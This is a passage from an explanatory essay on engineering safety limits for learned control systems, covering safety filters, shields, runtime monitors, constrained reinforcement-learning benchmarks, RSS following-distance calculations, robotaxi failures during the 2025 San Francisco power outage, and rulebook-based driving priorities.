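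Some engineers also use a learned component inside the filter. Physics equations describe the complicated behaviour of tyres on slippery roads poorly, so Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Koopman Operator-informed Safety Command Governor for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a neural network to predict how the vehicle will move, in a form that keeps the quadratic program easy to solve. Their filter then makes the smallest change to the driving torque that keeps the car from sliding sideways. It improved stability in tests that connected real control hardware to a simulated car. But the proof holds only if the car moves as the network predicts, and the network is least reliable in conditions that were rare in its training data, which are often the conditions in which a car slides.

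### Shields

A shield does a similar job for systems that choose among a limited number of actions. For example, suppose a car on a road divided into cells can move zero to three cells per step and change its speed by only one cell per step. It is moving at two cells per step, with three free cells between it and a parked van. If it speeds up to three, it uses all the free cells and still needs three more to stop. If it stays at two, it has one cell left, exactly the one it needs to stop. The shield therefore forbids speeding up and lets the learned controller choose between holding its speed and slowing down.

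Engineers calculate in advance which actions are safe by working backwards from collisions. When other road users are involved, the engineers treat the problem as a game against an opponent who always makes the worst move for the car. The result is a shield, which can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

A shield relies on information about the car's state, which is always slightly old because cameras and the software that interprets them take time. With a half-second delay, a car doing 25 mph has already travelled 5.6 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second may be up to 0.75 metres from where the camera saw them. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops shields that cope with delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

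A strict shield, which plans for the worst move, might also hardly let a car drive past a pedestrian on the pavement, because any pedestrian could step into the road. A probabilistic shield uses a model of how pedestrians usually move and blocks only actions that make a collision too likely. This is more practical, but the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the model, and a child chasing a ball may not move as the model predicts. Cano Córdoba compares a probabilistic shield with ordinary automatic emergency braking in a simulated car park.

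Wen and colleagues say that methods of this kind tend to become either too pessimistic or too demanding to compute. For example, ten road users who can each be in any of 1,000 places have 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Engineers can shield one manoeuvre in a car park, but for a city street they have to leave most of the detail out of the model.

### Handing control to a simpler system

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from the learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have already verified when danger approaches. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that much research tries to make the AI itself safe when it would be enough to use the AI safely.

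Winther and Fredriksen start from a plant, such as a chemical works, that already has a conventional control system. The operator adds an AI controller and a monitor. In each control cycle, the monitor decides which controller runs the plant in the next cycle. If the plant also has a separate emergency shutdown system, a bad decision by the AI may trigger needless shutdowns, but the shutdown system still prevents an accident. Winther and Fredriksen call this a problem of reliability rather than safety, and a reliability problem needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

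Without a separate shutdown system, the operator has more to prove:

- The monitor notices trouble and switches before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the plant safe from the moment it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

None of these claims is about how the AI works, so the AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant. The drawback is that if the AI finds an unusual but better way to run the process, a monitor built on conventional knowledge may reject it.

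This argument is convincing for a chemical plant, where ordinary instruments measure temperature and pressure directly, but less so for a robotaxi. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and simple rules, and keep its lane by following a cable under the road. But few cities will lay cables under every street, and although radar can detect something 16 metres ahead, it can't detect that a person on the kerb is about to step out.

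At 25 mph, 16 metres is also the shortest distance in which the car can stop. A monitor that has to detect danger earlier may need to recognise people and predict what they will do. Engineers usually give those tasks to learned components, in which case the system's safety again depends on a neural network.

### Limits imposed only in training

Developers can instead try to teach the network the limit, usually through constrained reinforcement learning with a limit on average cost. In the largest recent comparison of such methods, *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included reaching a goal without entering hazardous areas and walking below a speed limit. They ran each method ten times, for 500 million steps per run, and counted the result as safe if the average cost per episode was below 25.

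| Method | How it treats the limit | Within limit, easiest 8 | Within limit, hardest 8 | Within limit, all 24 | Highest reward within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 7 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the robot how much of its cost budget is left | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 6 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
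| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 5 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price of cost, with damping | 8 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Takes small steps that bound the expected cost | 6 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price of cost | 7 | 8 | 23 | 2 |

(The counts come from Tomilin and colleagues' rounded percentages.)

PPOCost, which uses a fixed weight, kept to the limit in seven of the eight easiest versions but only two of the hardest, so a weight that works in one setting may fail in another. PPOLag was by far the most dependable method, but it rarely earned the most reward. P3O most often earned the most reward, but it broke the limit in 7 of the 24 versions.

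Because the limit applies to an average, a robot can pass without being safe in every episode. In the speed-limit task, a robot incurs a cost for each step it spends speeding, so one with an average cost of 24 passes even if it speeds in every episode.

The loss of reward depends on the method as well as the limit. In one episode of the easiest goal-reaching task, a robot trained with CRPO reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for a robot that ignored the hazards. In a task where a humanoid robot must walk under a low ceiling, two methods met the limit, but one earned 4,988 points and the other 2,719. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPOLag. Tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

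A safety limit does not always reduce performance. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) reports that robots trained with a safety limit never violated it in the navigation tasks. In an object-pushing task, they earned more reward than a robot trained without the limit, perhaps because the limit steered them away from a poor strategy.

The robots in the table received exact measurements of their own state and, in the navigation tasks, lidar readings. In the result most relevant to robotaxis, Tomilin and colleagues gave them small camera images instead, and no method learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks, not even those that ignored safety. In the other three, the robots earned less reward and found it harder to stay within the limit. Commercial driving systems learn from far more data and much better images, so they may not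 have the same trouble, but the result suggests that tests on robots with exact measurements are weak evidence about cars with cameras.

### Why trained limits slip

Methods that adjust the penalty for unsafe behavior tend to overshoot. The robot takes a while to respond to a higher penalty, and the penalty keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the robot is back within the limit, the penalty is so high that the robot has become overcautious. The penalty then falls, and the cycle starts again. According to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods fail to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillate near the limit.

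*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an immediate correction that depends on how far the robot is over the limit and how sensitive the cost is to a change in the network. CSPO kept the cost below a limit of 25 in all nine tasks tested. PPOLag exceeded the limit in four tasks, mostly by a little, and IPO exceeded it in eight. On one task, in which a simulated car has to press buttons, IPO earned the most reward, 1.13 against 0.70 for CSPO, but its cost of 34.7 was over the limit.

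CSPO still breaks the limit during training. In three walking and running tasks, it took between two and seven rounds of training, on average, to recover from a violation. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they would on a public road. Final results can also hide violations that happened during training. In Tomilin and colleagues' speed-limit task, P3O finished within the limit after exceeding it by more than 100% on average during training.

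*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests such methods on industrial planning problems. In one problem, most methods eventually reduced violations of the inventory limits to a low level, but some kept exceeding them more often than others. Occasional violations are more serious in driving, where a single one could kill a cyclist, than in a factory, which can correct an overfull warehouse.

### The sepsis software

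Habli and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 study by Jia and colleagues, discuss sepsis software that is penalized during training when it recommends a vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure. They want the safety case to connect this penalty with the clinical risk behind it, so that doctors and engineers can trace each to the other.

A penalty prevents dangerous advice only if it is larger than the dangerous treatment's lead in the model's scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model scores each treatment by the patient's expected chance of survival, and the penalty is 5 points. For one patient with high blood pressure, it scores a vasopressor at 81 and no vasopressor at 80, perhaps because of a quirk in the hospital records it learned from. The penalty lowers the 81 to 76, so the model no longer recommends the vasopressor. For another patient, it wrongly scores the vasopressor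 at 88. The penalty lowers this to 83, which is still higher than the 80 for no vasopressor, so the model still gives the dangerous advice.

A rule written in a few lines of ordinary code, withholding the recommendation above a set blood pressure, would stop both errors. It would also withhold the recommendation in the rare case where a doctor had a good reason to want it, and it would fail if the blood-pressure reading was wrong. A developer can use both the penalty, to make bad advice rarer, and the rule, to block what remains.

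Counting risky recommendations before and after the change would show whether the penalty had altered the model, but not whether patients do better. Researchers usually test such software on the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, and nobody knows how those patients would have fared if their doctors had followed the software's advice.

### When the measurements are wrong

The motorway filter keeps the car 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, as measured by its sensors. If the sensor errors are small, engineers can allow for them by adding a margin. For example, if the radar may overstate the gap by 2 metres and the speedometer may read 0.5 m/s too low, the car could be 2 + (1.8 × 0.5), or 2.9 metres, too close, so the engineers add 2.9 metres to the required gap.

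An error in the other car's speed has a different effect, because it distorts the filter's estimate of how fast the gap is changing. If the car in front is 1 m/s slower than the sensors report, the true gap can settle up to 1/α metres below the required one. That is 2 metres when α is 0.5 and half a metre when α is 2. The lower setting, which brakes earlier and more gently, is therefore more sensitive to this error. Control engineers call a system input-to-state safe if a bounded disturbance leads to only a bounded breach of the safety limit. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies this property to cars.

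Margins don't help when the error has no useful bound. If a detector fails to notice a cyclist, the filter treats the road as empty, and its proof is still valid but covers only an empty road. At the junction with the parked van, a cyclist rides out in 100 of every million crossings. Suppose the filter prevents every collision with a cyclist it knows about, and the car injures every cyclist the detector misses. To keep injuries below 2 per million crossings, the detector must miss fewer than 1 cyclist in 50, because no improvement to the filter can make up for missed detections.

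A second detector helps if it fails on different occasions. Two independent detectors that each miss 1 cyclist in 50 would both miss only 1 in 2,500. But if half of each detector's misses happen because the street is too dark for either, they both miss about 1 in 100. A monitor that relies on the same cameras and network as the driving system will also often be wrong at the same time.

Conditions outside the operational design domain cause a similar failure. A filter that assumes dry roads and gentle braking accepts the 50-metre gap in the example above, but on ice the car needs 116 metres. The filter cannot detect this unless something else measures the road's grip. The developer therefore needs another monitor to detect when the car has left its design domain, and a fallback, such as slowing down or pulling over, that still works outside it.

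Some evidence suggests that monitors help. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor at the roadside. The monitor combines its own sensor data with what nearby automated cars detect, predicts the next three seconds, and checks for likely collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and stalled cars. It then sends a safer path to each automated car whose plan looks dangerous, with cautious braking as a last resort. In simulated traffic with seven different driving systems, it reduced safety violations by 88% on average. The benchmark's overall driving score rose by 70%, so the monitor did not make traffic worse.

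A roadside camera might well see the cyclist behind the van, which the robotaxi cannot do however much computing power it has. But about one violation in eight remained. Wang and colleagues' score for how well the monitor identifies unsafe cars implies that it missed at most 8% of them. They also state that their safety argument assumes accurate perception and prediction, and the monitor uses neural networks for both.

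A developer who adopts a filter or a monitor therefore still has to make a statistical claim about perception, but this claim is narrower than one about the whole car and easier to test. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1 cyclist in 50, the developer needs about 150 encounters without a miss, compared with the 1.5 million injury-free crossings that road testing alone would take. The 150 encounters have to resemble those on the road, including the ones at dusk, in rain and with a child on a scooter. If the test leaves these out, the car can break the limit even though its detector passed.

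## What safety limits cost, and when they conflict with one another

A filter that keeps a robotaxi 1.8 seconds behind the car in front leaves road empty that another car could have used. The best-known attempt to set such gaps without holding up traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would stop it from driving at all. RSS instead requires that the car never cause a crash and that it be able to cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

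### The price of a following distance

For a car following another, the mistake to prepare for is sudden braking. RSS assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as a stated maximum, *B*. The car behind takes *ρ* (rho) seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at rate *b* or harder until it stops. If the rear car is travelling at *v* and the front car at *u*, the smallest safe gap is

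*gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B,*

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, a response time of half a second gives a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A response time of one second gives 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap, a lane carries 3,600 × 20 ÷ (gap + 5) cars an hour. The extra half-second of response time therefore cuts the lane's capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour to 1,170, or by 26%.

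The other assumptions matter at least as much:

| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Response 0.5 s, own braking 4, front car's braking 8 | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| Response 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,171 |
| Own braking 6 | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
| Front car's braking at most 6 | 32.0 m | 1,944 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,023 |

A busy motorway lane often carries around 2,000 cars an hour, partly because many human drivers follow too closely to stop in time.

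The car behind cannot determine how good the brakes of the car ahead are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a high value of *B* makes the proof hold in more real cases but also makes the car more defensive, and they want regulators to set the value. The last row is their extreme case, where a car has to treat everything ahead as stationary. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". So although RSS has the form of a hard limit, choosing *B* already involves trading safety against traffic flow.

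Several studies find the original version of RSS too cautious. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that its long following distance reduces traffic efficiency. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) tests a modified following distance on car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai freeways, aiming to make RSS less conservative without making it less safe. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) also finds the traffic efficiency of RSS unsatisfactory and proposes a different strategy for junctions without signals, where the order in which cars cross largely determines the delay. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points to an extension that lets a car swerve as well as brake, so it needs much less room.

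It is harder to say how a longer gap affects a whole road network. *MIXSim* (2026) simulates a grid of city streets where 45% of the cars are automated. Cutting those cars' time gap from 3.0 seconds to 0.6 reduced the total time vehicles spent in the network by 46%, from 2,291 vehicle-hours to 1,232. The RSS gaps of 40 and 56.5 metres are 2.0 and 2.8 seconds at that speed, closer to the slower 3.0-second setting than to the 0.6-second one. The study presents its time gaps as simulation settings, not recommendations, and 0.6 seconds would be far too short under the RSS assumptions above.

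Earlier simulations give conflicting results on whether automated following changes capacity. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reviews several that found adaptive cruise control made almost no difference, and one in which congestion vanished once a quarter of the cars had it. The table suggests one reason, which is that the result depends largely on the gap chosen for the simulation. Limits on where a system may drive can also reduce capacity. In *Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions*, Alms and Wagner simulate self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver when they reach the limits of what they can handle, and find that these handovers reduce the capacity of a two-lane highway.

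### Robotaxis that stop when unsure

When a precaution only causes delay, the loss is different in kind from an injury. The choice is harder when a precaution protects one person but endangers another.

Automated vehicles generally stop when they are unsure or confused, Fortune (2025) reports. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of automated vehicles interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen write that nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person, although the delays and distraction created risk. They also ask what would happen if a power cut or an earthquake affected a whole fleet at once.

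On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. In its account of a later hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. It also reports that at least three directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the city's Waymo fleet at about 1,000 cars, so the figure of 1,500 probably counts some cars more than once. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is consistent with that explanation.

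According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed while the cars waited in the road.

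A sensible check can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers each handle one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 600 requests an hour, and most cars get an answer almost immediately. In an outage it sends 1,800. The backlog then grows by 600 an hour, so a car that joins the queue after one hour waits half an hour, even though no car has become less careful. At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

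Waymo paused its service during the outage and directed its cars to pull over. Afterwards it began sending them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. The change to the cars partly relaxes a precaution, because a car that requests help less often probably takes slightly more risk at each junction, but it also leaves the road clearer for ambulances.

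Obeying traffic lights is nearly always right, but in Austin it conflicted with obeying police officers, who are entitled to override the lights. The Austin Chronicle describes the emergency response to a shooting on 1 March 2026 that killed four people, including the gunman. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Four or five more Waymos then sat at a junction while ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police waved them on for several minutes, but the cars did not move until someone reached Waymo's remote staff. City officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care. A police lieutenant told the council that the cars obeyed signals better than they obeyed officers.

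The problem continued in San Francisco after the outage. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic after the fireworks, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

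Driverless cars also sometimes move when they should stop, so regulators have to discourage this error as well as unnecessary stopping. Austin's school district wrote in November 2025 that Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, once while a pupil was still in the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed.

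California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the state's new rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed to robotaxis, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. Companies must also report how often their cars become immobilised, and the state can restrict the size of a fleet. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the maker has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

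In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers, the federal regulator describes "a clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking emergency crews and driving into active emergency scenes, and rejects the idea that these are rare edge cases (NHTSA, 2026). The agency also plans performance standards that test particular driving skills. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards aimed specifically at cars that block responders.

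### One threshold for two kinds of error

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain, the car must either stop or go. Detectors involve a simpler version of the same choice, which makes it easier to measure.

For example, the safety requirements for a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the fire service contain two limits. The system must find 95% of fires, and it may raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. Both errors endanger people. A missed fire spreads before anyone warns the residents. A false alert sends a crew to a place with no fire when it may be needed at a real one, and crews who make enough such trips will be slower to respond to the next alert.

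As with the robotaxi's pedestrian detector, one threshold on a score sets both error rates. Some fires are small or half hidden by smoke and get low scores, while a sunlit metal roof may get a high one, so a threshold low enough to catch the faint fires also lets in some roofs. In this invented example, the satellite examines a million patches of ground in a month and 200 of them contain fires:

| Alert threshold | Fires found | Share found | False alerts | Limits met |
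|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 | 98% | 140 | Fires only |
| 0.5 | 191 | 95.5% | 70 | Fires only |
| 0.6 | 187 | 93.5% | 45 | False alerts only |
| 0.8 | 170 | 85% | 15 | False alerts only |

If the results change steadily between 0.5 and 0.6, no threshold meets both limits. The engineers would then need a detector whose scores separate fires from roofs more cleanly. The detector may wrongly flag at most one fireless patch in 19,000.

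Changing conditions also affect the two limits differently. If the operator doubles the area that the satellite covers, the same detector still finds 95% of fires but raises twice as many false alerts. And 52 false alerts are a bigger problem in months with few fires. In a month with 200 fires, a system exactly at both limits sends 190 real alerts, so about one alert in five is false. In a month with 20 fires, it sends 19 real alerts, and nearly three in four are false. A fire crew would probably trust the system much less in the second month, although it met the same requirements.

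Engineers can sometimes avoid the trade-off between missed fires and false alerts by accepting a delay. For example, they could set the threshold at 0.3 and send an alert only when two successive images both show a fire. If the errors in the two images were independent, the system would still find 96% of fires and would eliminate almost all the false alerts. But each alert would have to wait for the satellite's next pass, and in practice a hot roof will often look like a fire in both images, so more false alerts would remain.

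Designers can also make false alarms less harmful. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard at the last moment, so a false alarm can get the car hit from behind. Makers therefore tune the system to raise very few false alarms, which makes it miss more real dangers. *Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?* (2018), by the Mobileye researchers behind RSS, proposes braking earlier and more gently. A false alarm would then only slow the car a little, so makers could set a more sensitive threshold. The paper estimates that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. That figure is a projection rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound and applies well beyond cars.

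Five American hospitals have tried the same trade-off on real patients, using a sepsis alarm called TREWS that Henry, Adams and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. It flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Doctors and other qualified staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 34 of every 100 alerts. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first order for antibiotics came nearly two hours sooner than when they confirmed it later, dismissed it or never dealt with it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but staff may still have been quickest with the most obvious cases, so the alarm may not account for the whole difference.

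Staff kept responding even though they agreed with only about a third of the alerts. They probably would not have done so with the sepsis alarm that Wong and colleagues tested at the University of Michigan a year earlier. It raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have produced more alerts for nurses to ignore. Pilots also tend to ignore needless warnings, so the designers of ACAS X made the system penalize each alert.

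### Do fairness, privacy and explainability cost safety?

Measurements give only mixed support to the common assumption that achieving these three qualities requires giving up accuracy, and that less accuracy in a safety-critical system means more injuries.

Whether making a system fairer also makes it safer depends largely on how the developers do it. Suppose a robotaxi's detector misses 1% of adults and 3% of children. The developers could equalise the rates by making the detector worse at seeing adults, which would put adults at more risk and make children no safer. They could instead collect more pictures of children until it misses 1% of each group, which would cost money but improve both fairness and safety. In a 2022 study of software that reads chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues found that the methods that equalised performance between groups did so by worsening it for all of them.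 But Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported in 2021 that they could make predictions fairer in several areas of public policy, including housing safety inspections, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They adjusted how many people or buildings the system selected from each group instead of retraining the model. If a safety rule limited the miss rate of the worst-served group, rather than the difference between groups, developers could not meet it just by making the system worse for everyone else.

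The trade-off is clearer for privacy, and its size depends on how strong a guarantee people want. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single person's record can change the model much. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied it in 2024 to about 193,000 chest X-rays. Accuracy fell, and there were signs that it fell most for difficult diagnoses, where doctors most need help. In the same year, Ziller and colleagues showed that a much weaker guarantee still defeated attempts to reconstruct patients' images, with almost no loss of accuracy. A hospital worried only about reconstruction can therefore use the weaker guarantee, but also hiding whether a given person was in the data may mean accepting more wrong diagnoses.

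Making a model explainable does not always make it less accurate. In a 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues used a model that doctors could read as a set of curves to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to interpret. The curves also revealed that the model had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care. A doctor who followed the model might have sent those patients home.

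That study used tables of medical measurements, where simple models do well. Nobody has a comparably readable model that finds a cyclist in a camera image. RSS is readable, so anyone can check its formula after a crash, but it keeps the car further back than many drivers would. Explanations can also do harm. In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the computer's advice whether or not it was right. Explanations are meant to help human supervisors catch wrong advice, but in some settings a persuasive one makes them more likely to miss it.

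### More limits, a wider boundary or open balancing

People who see safety as a set of limits can respond to the blocked ambulance by adding another limit. California has done this, and its rules give inspectors something definite to check, such as whether someone answered the phone within 30 seconds. But every new limit can conflict with existing ones. A car ordered to leave a closed area within two minutes may be unable to comply if it must wait for someone to confirm its choice before entering a dark junction, or if it is stuck in traffic. On 20 December the affected area covered nearly a third of the city.

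On Waymo's figures, its fleet had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. People who judge robotaxis by total harm can argue that this makes the cars well worth having, even though they hindered three emergency crews. That is a good argument against banning robotaxis, though it does little to justify leaving their faults unfixed. The total is also incomplete. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, points out that crash statistics don't count cars that block emergency crews, and they also don't count a patient who dies because an ambulance came late.

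Another response is to define the system more broadly, to include the remote workers, the phone network and the fire engine behind the robotaxi. Stopping then no longer automatically counts as safe. Koopman and Widen expected this approach to need new definitions of safety, but NHTSA used an existing term. In its letter, NHTSA described the failure to deal with emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for gaps in a car's specification or abilities. This lends some support to Nolte and colleagues, who think the existing vocabulary can cover such problems.

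A rough calculation, again with invented figures, suggests how much the boundary matters. Suppose that crossing a dark junction unaided injures someone 2 times in a million, and that a remote check reduces this to 1. Over 7,000 crossings, the checks would prevent 0.007 injuries, or about one in every 140 such outages. If delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes has even a 1% chance of causing a death, the checks did more harm than good that day. On an ordinary day, when each check takes seconds, they are clearly worthwhile. The difference comes from the length of the queue, which an engineer who looks at one car at a time cannot see.

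Operators should test the whole fleet against a failure that affects many cars at once, before one happens. Koopman asks for roughly this in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), where he says regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. It is hard to decide how much such a test should cover. One broad enough to include ambulances could also take in the fleet's effects on buses and traffic, which no company can model in full.

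With a perfect model of the city, the fire service could learn that finding four more fires a month means 25 more false alerts, but someone would still have to decide whether that trade is worth making. That choice belongs in the open discussion that Habli and colleagues want. Nobody can hold that discussion in the middle of a blackout, but a city and a robotaxi company can agree beforehand how long a car may wait for an answer before it has to clear the road. For the wildfire detector, the discussion would also give the engineers information they lack, because only the crews can say how many false alerts a month they would put up with before they stopped hurrying.

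## Writing priorities so that they can be checked by machine

If a city and a robotaxi company agree on how long a car may block the road, they still have to write that limit in a form that the car's software can apply and an engineer can test. "Safety first" is too vague for planning software to use when comparing two paths around an obstacle.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy specified its cars' behaviour. Each rule scores a complete trajectory, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and a score of zero means the trajectory obeys the rule.

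The choice of score affects how the car drives. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent speeding, which gives a car that had to speed for one second to escape danger a reason to slow down again. It would have no such reason if the rule returned 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes. They never declare a trajectory infeasible, because a car with only bad options still has to take one of them.

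This requires a score for everything that matters, including values such as privacy that still have no agreed measure.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with a pre-order, which is a ranking where every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Rules can tie, and some pairs can be left unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. When every pair of rules is ranked and there are no ties, this is the lexicographic order.

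### A parked van on a narrow road

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a van parked in its lane, and a courier is standing beside the van. The car can wait a minute until the courier drives off, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the centre line. With invented scores, and the highest-ranking rule at the top:

| Rule | Unit of violation | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
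| Avoid collision | Impact speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1.5 m from pedestrians | Metres too close | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | Metres over the line | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Keep above 10 mph | Seconds below it | 60 | 3 | 5 |

All three trajectories tie on collisions. Squeezing past is ruled out because it passes too close to the courier. Waiting 60 seconds then beats crossing the line because lane keeping outranks speed, and waiting would still rank higher if the van stayed for hours.

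If lane keeping and speed are unranked relative to each other, squeezing past is still worse than both alternatives, because clearance outranks the only rules on which it does better. But waiting is better on lane keeping, crossing is better on speed, and no higher rule favours either, so the rulebook does not determine which the car should do. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave manufacturers free to settle details. But one company's cars could wait behind the van while another's drove round it, and both would comply.

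A developer cannot fix the endless wait by adding a rule at the bottom of the list, because Censi and colleagues prove that this preserves every strict preference the rulebook already implies, including the one for waiting. A rule against staying blocked has to go above lane keeping, where it also changes decisions in other situations. Their overtaking example puts such a rule at the top. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the car crossed the line to get around a stationary vehicle when clearance outranked lane keeping, and passed too close when the order was reversed.

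A single line of the ranking can also contain a serious value judgement. In another test, two oncoming vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car doing 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives the car more room to brake before the collision. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the planner keeps the car in its lane to avoid being at fault, even though it hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, not engineers, to settle such priorities after public debate.

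That debate could be long, because there may be many rules to rank. NuTonomy's cars used about 15, but full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. Sorting them into a dozen ranked groups leaves only 66 pairs of groups to debate, but rules of equal rank still have to be traded against each other. Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum for this, which brings weights back within each group.

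### Planners that relax the lowest rules first

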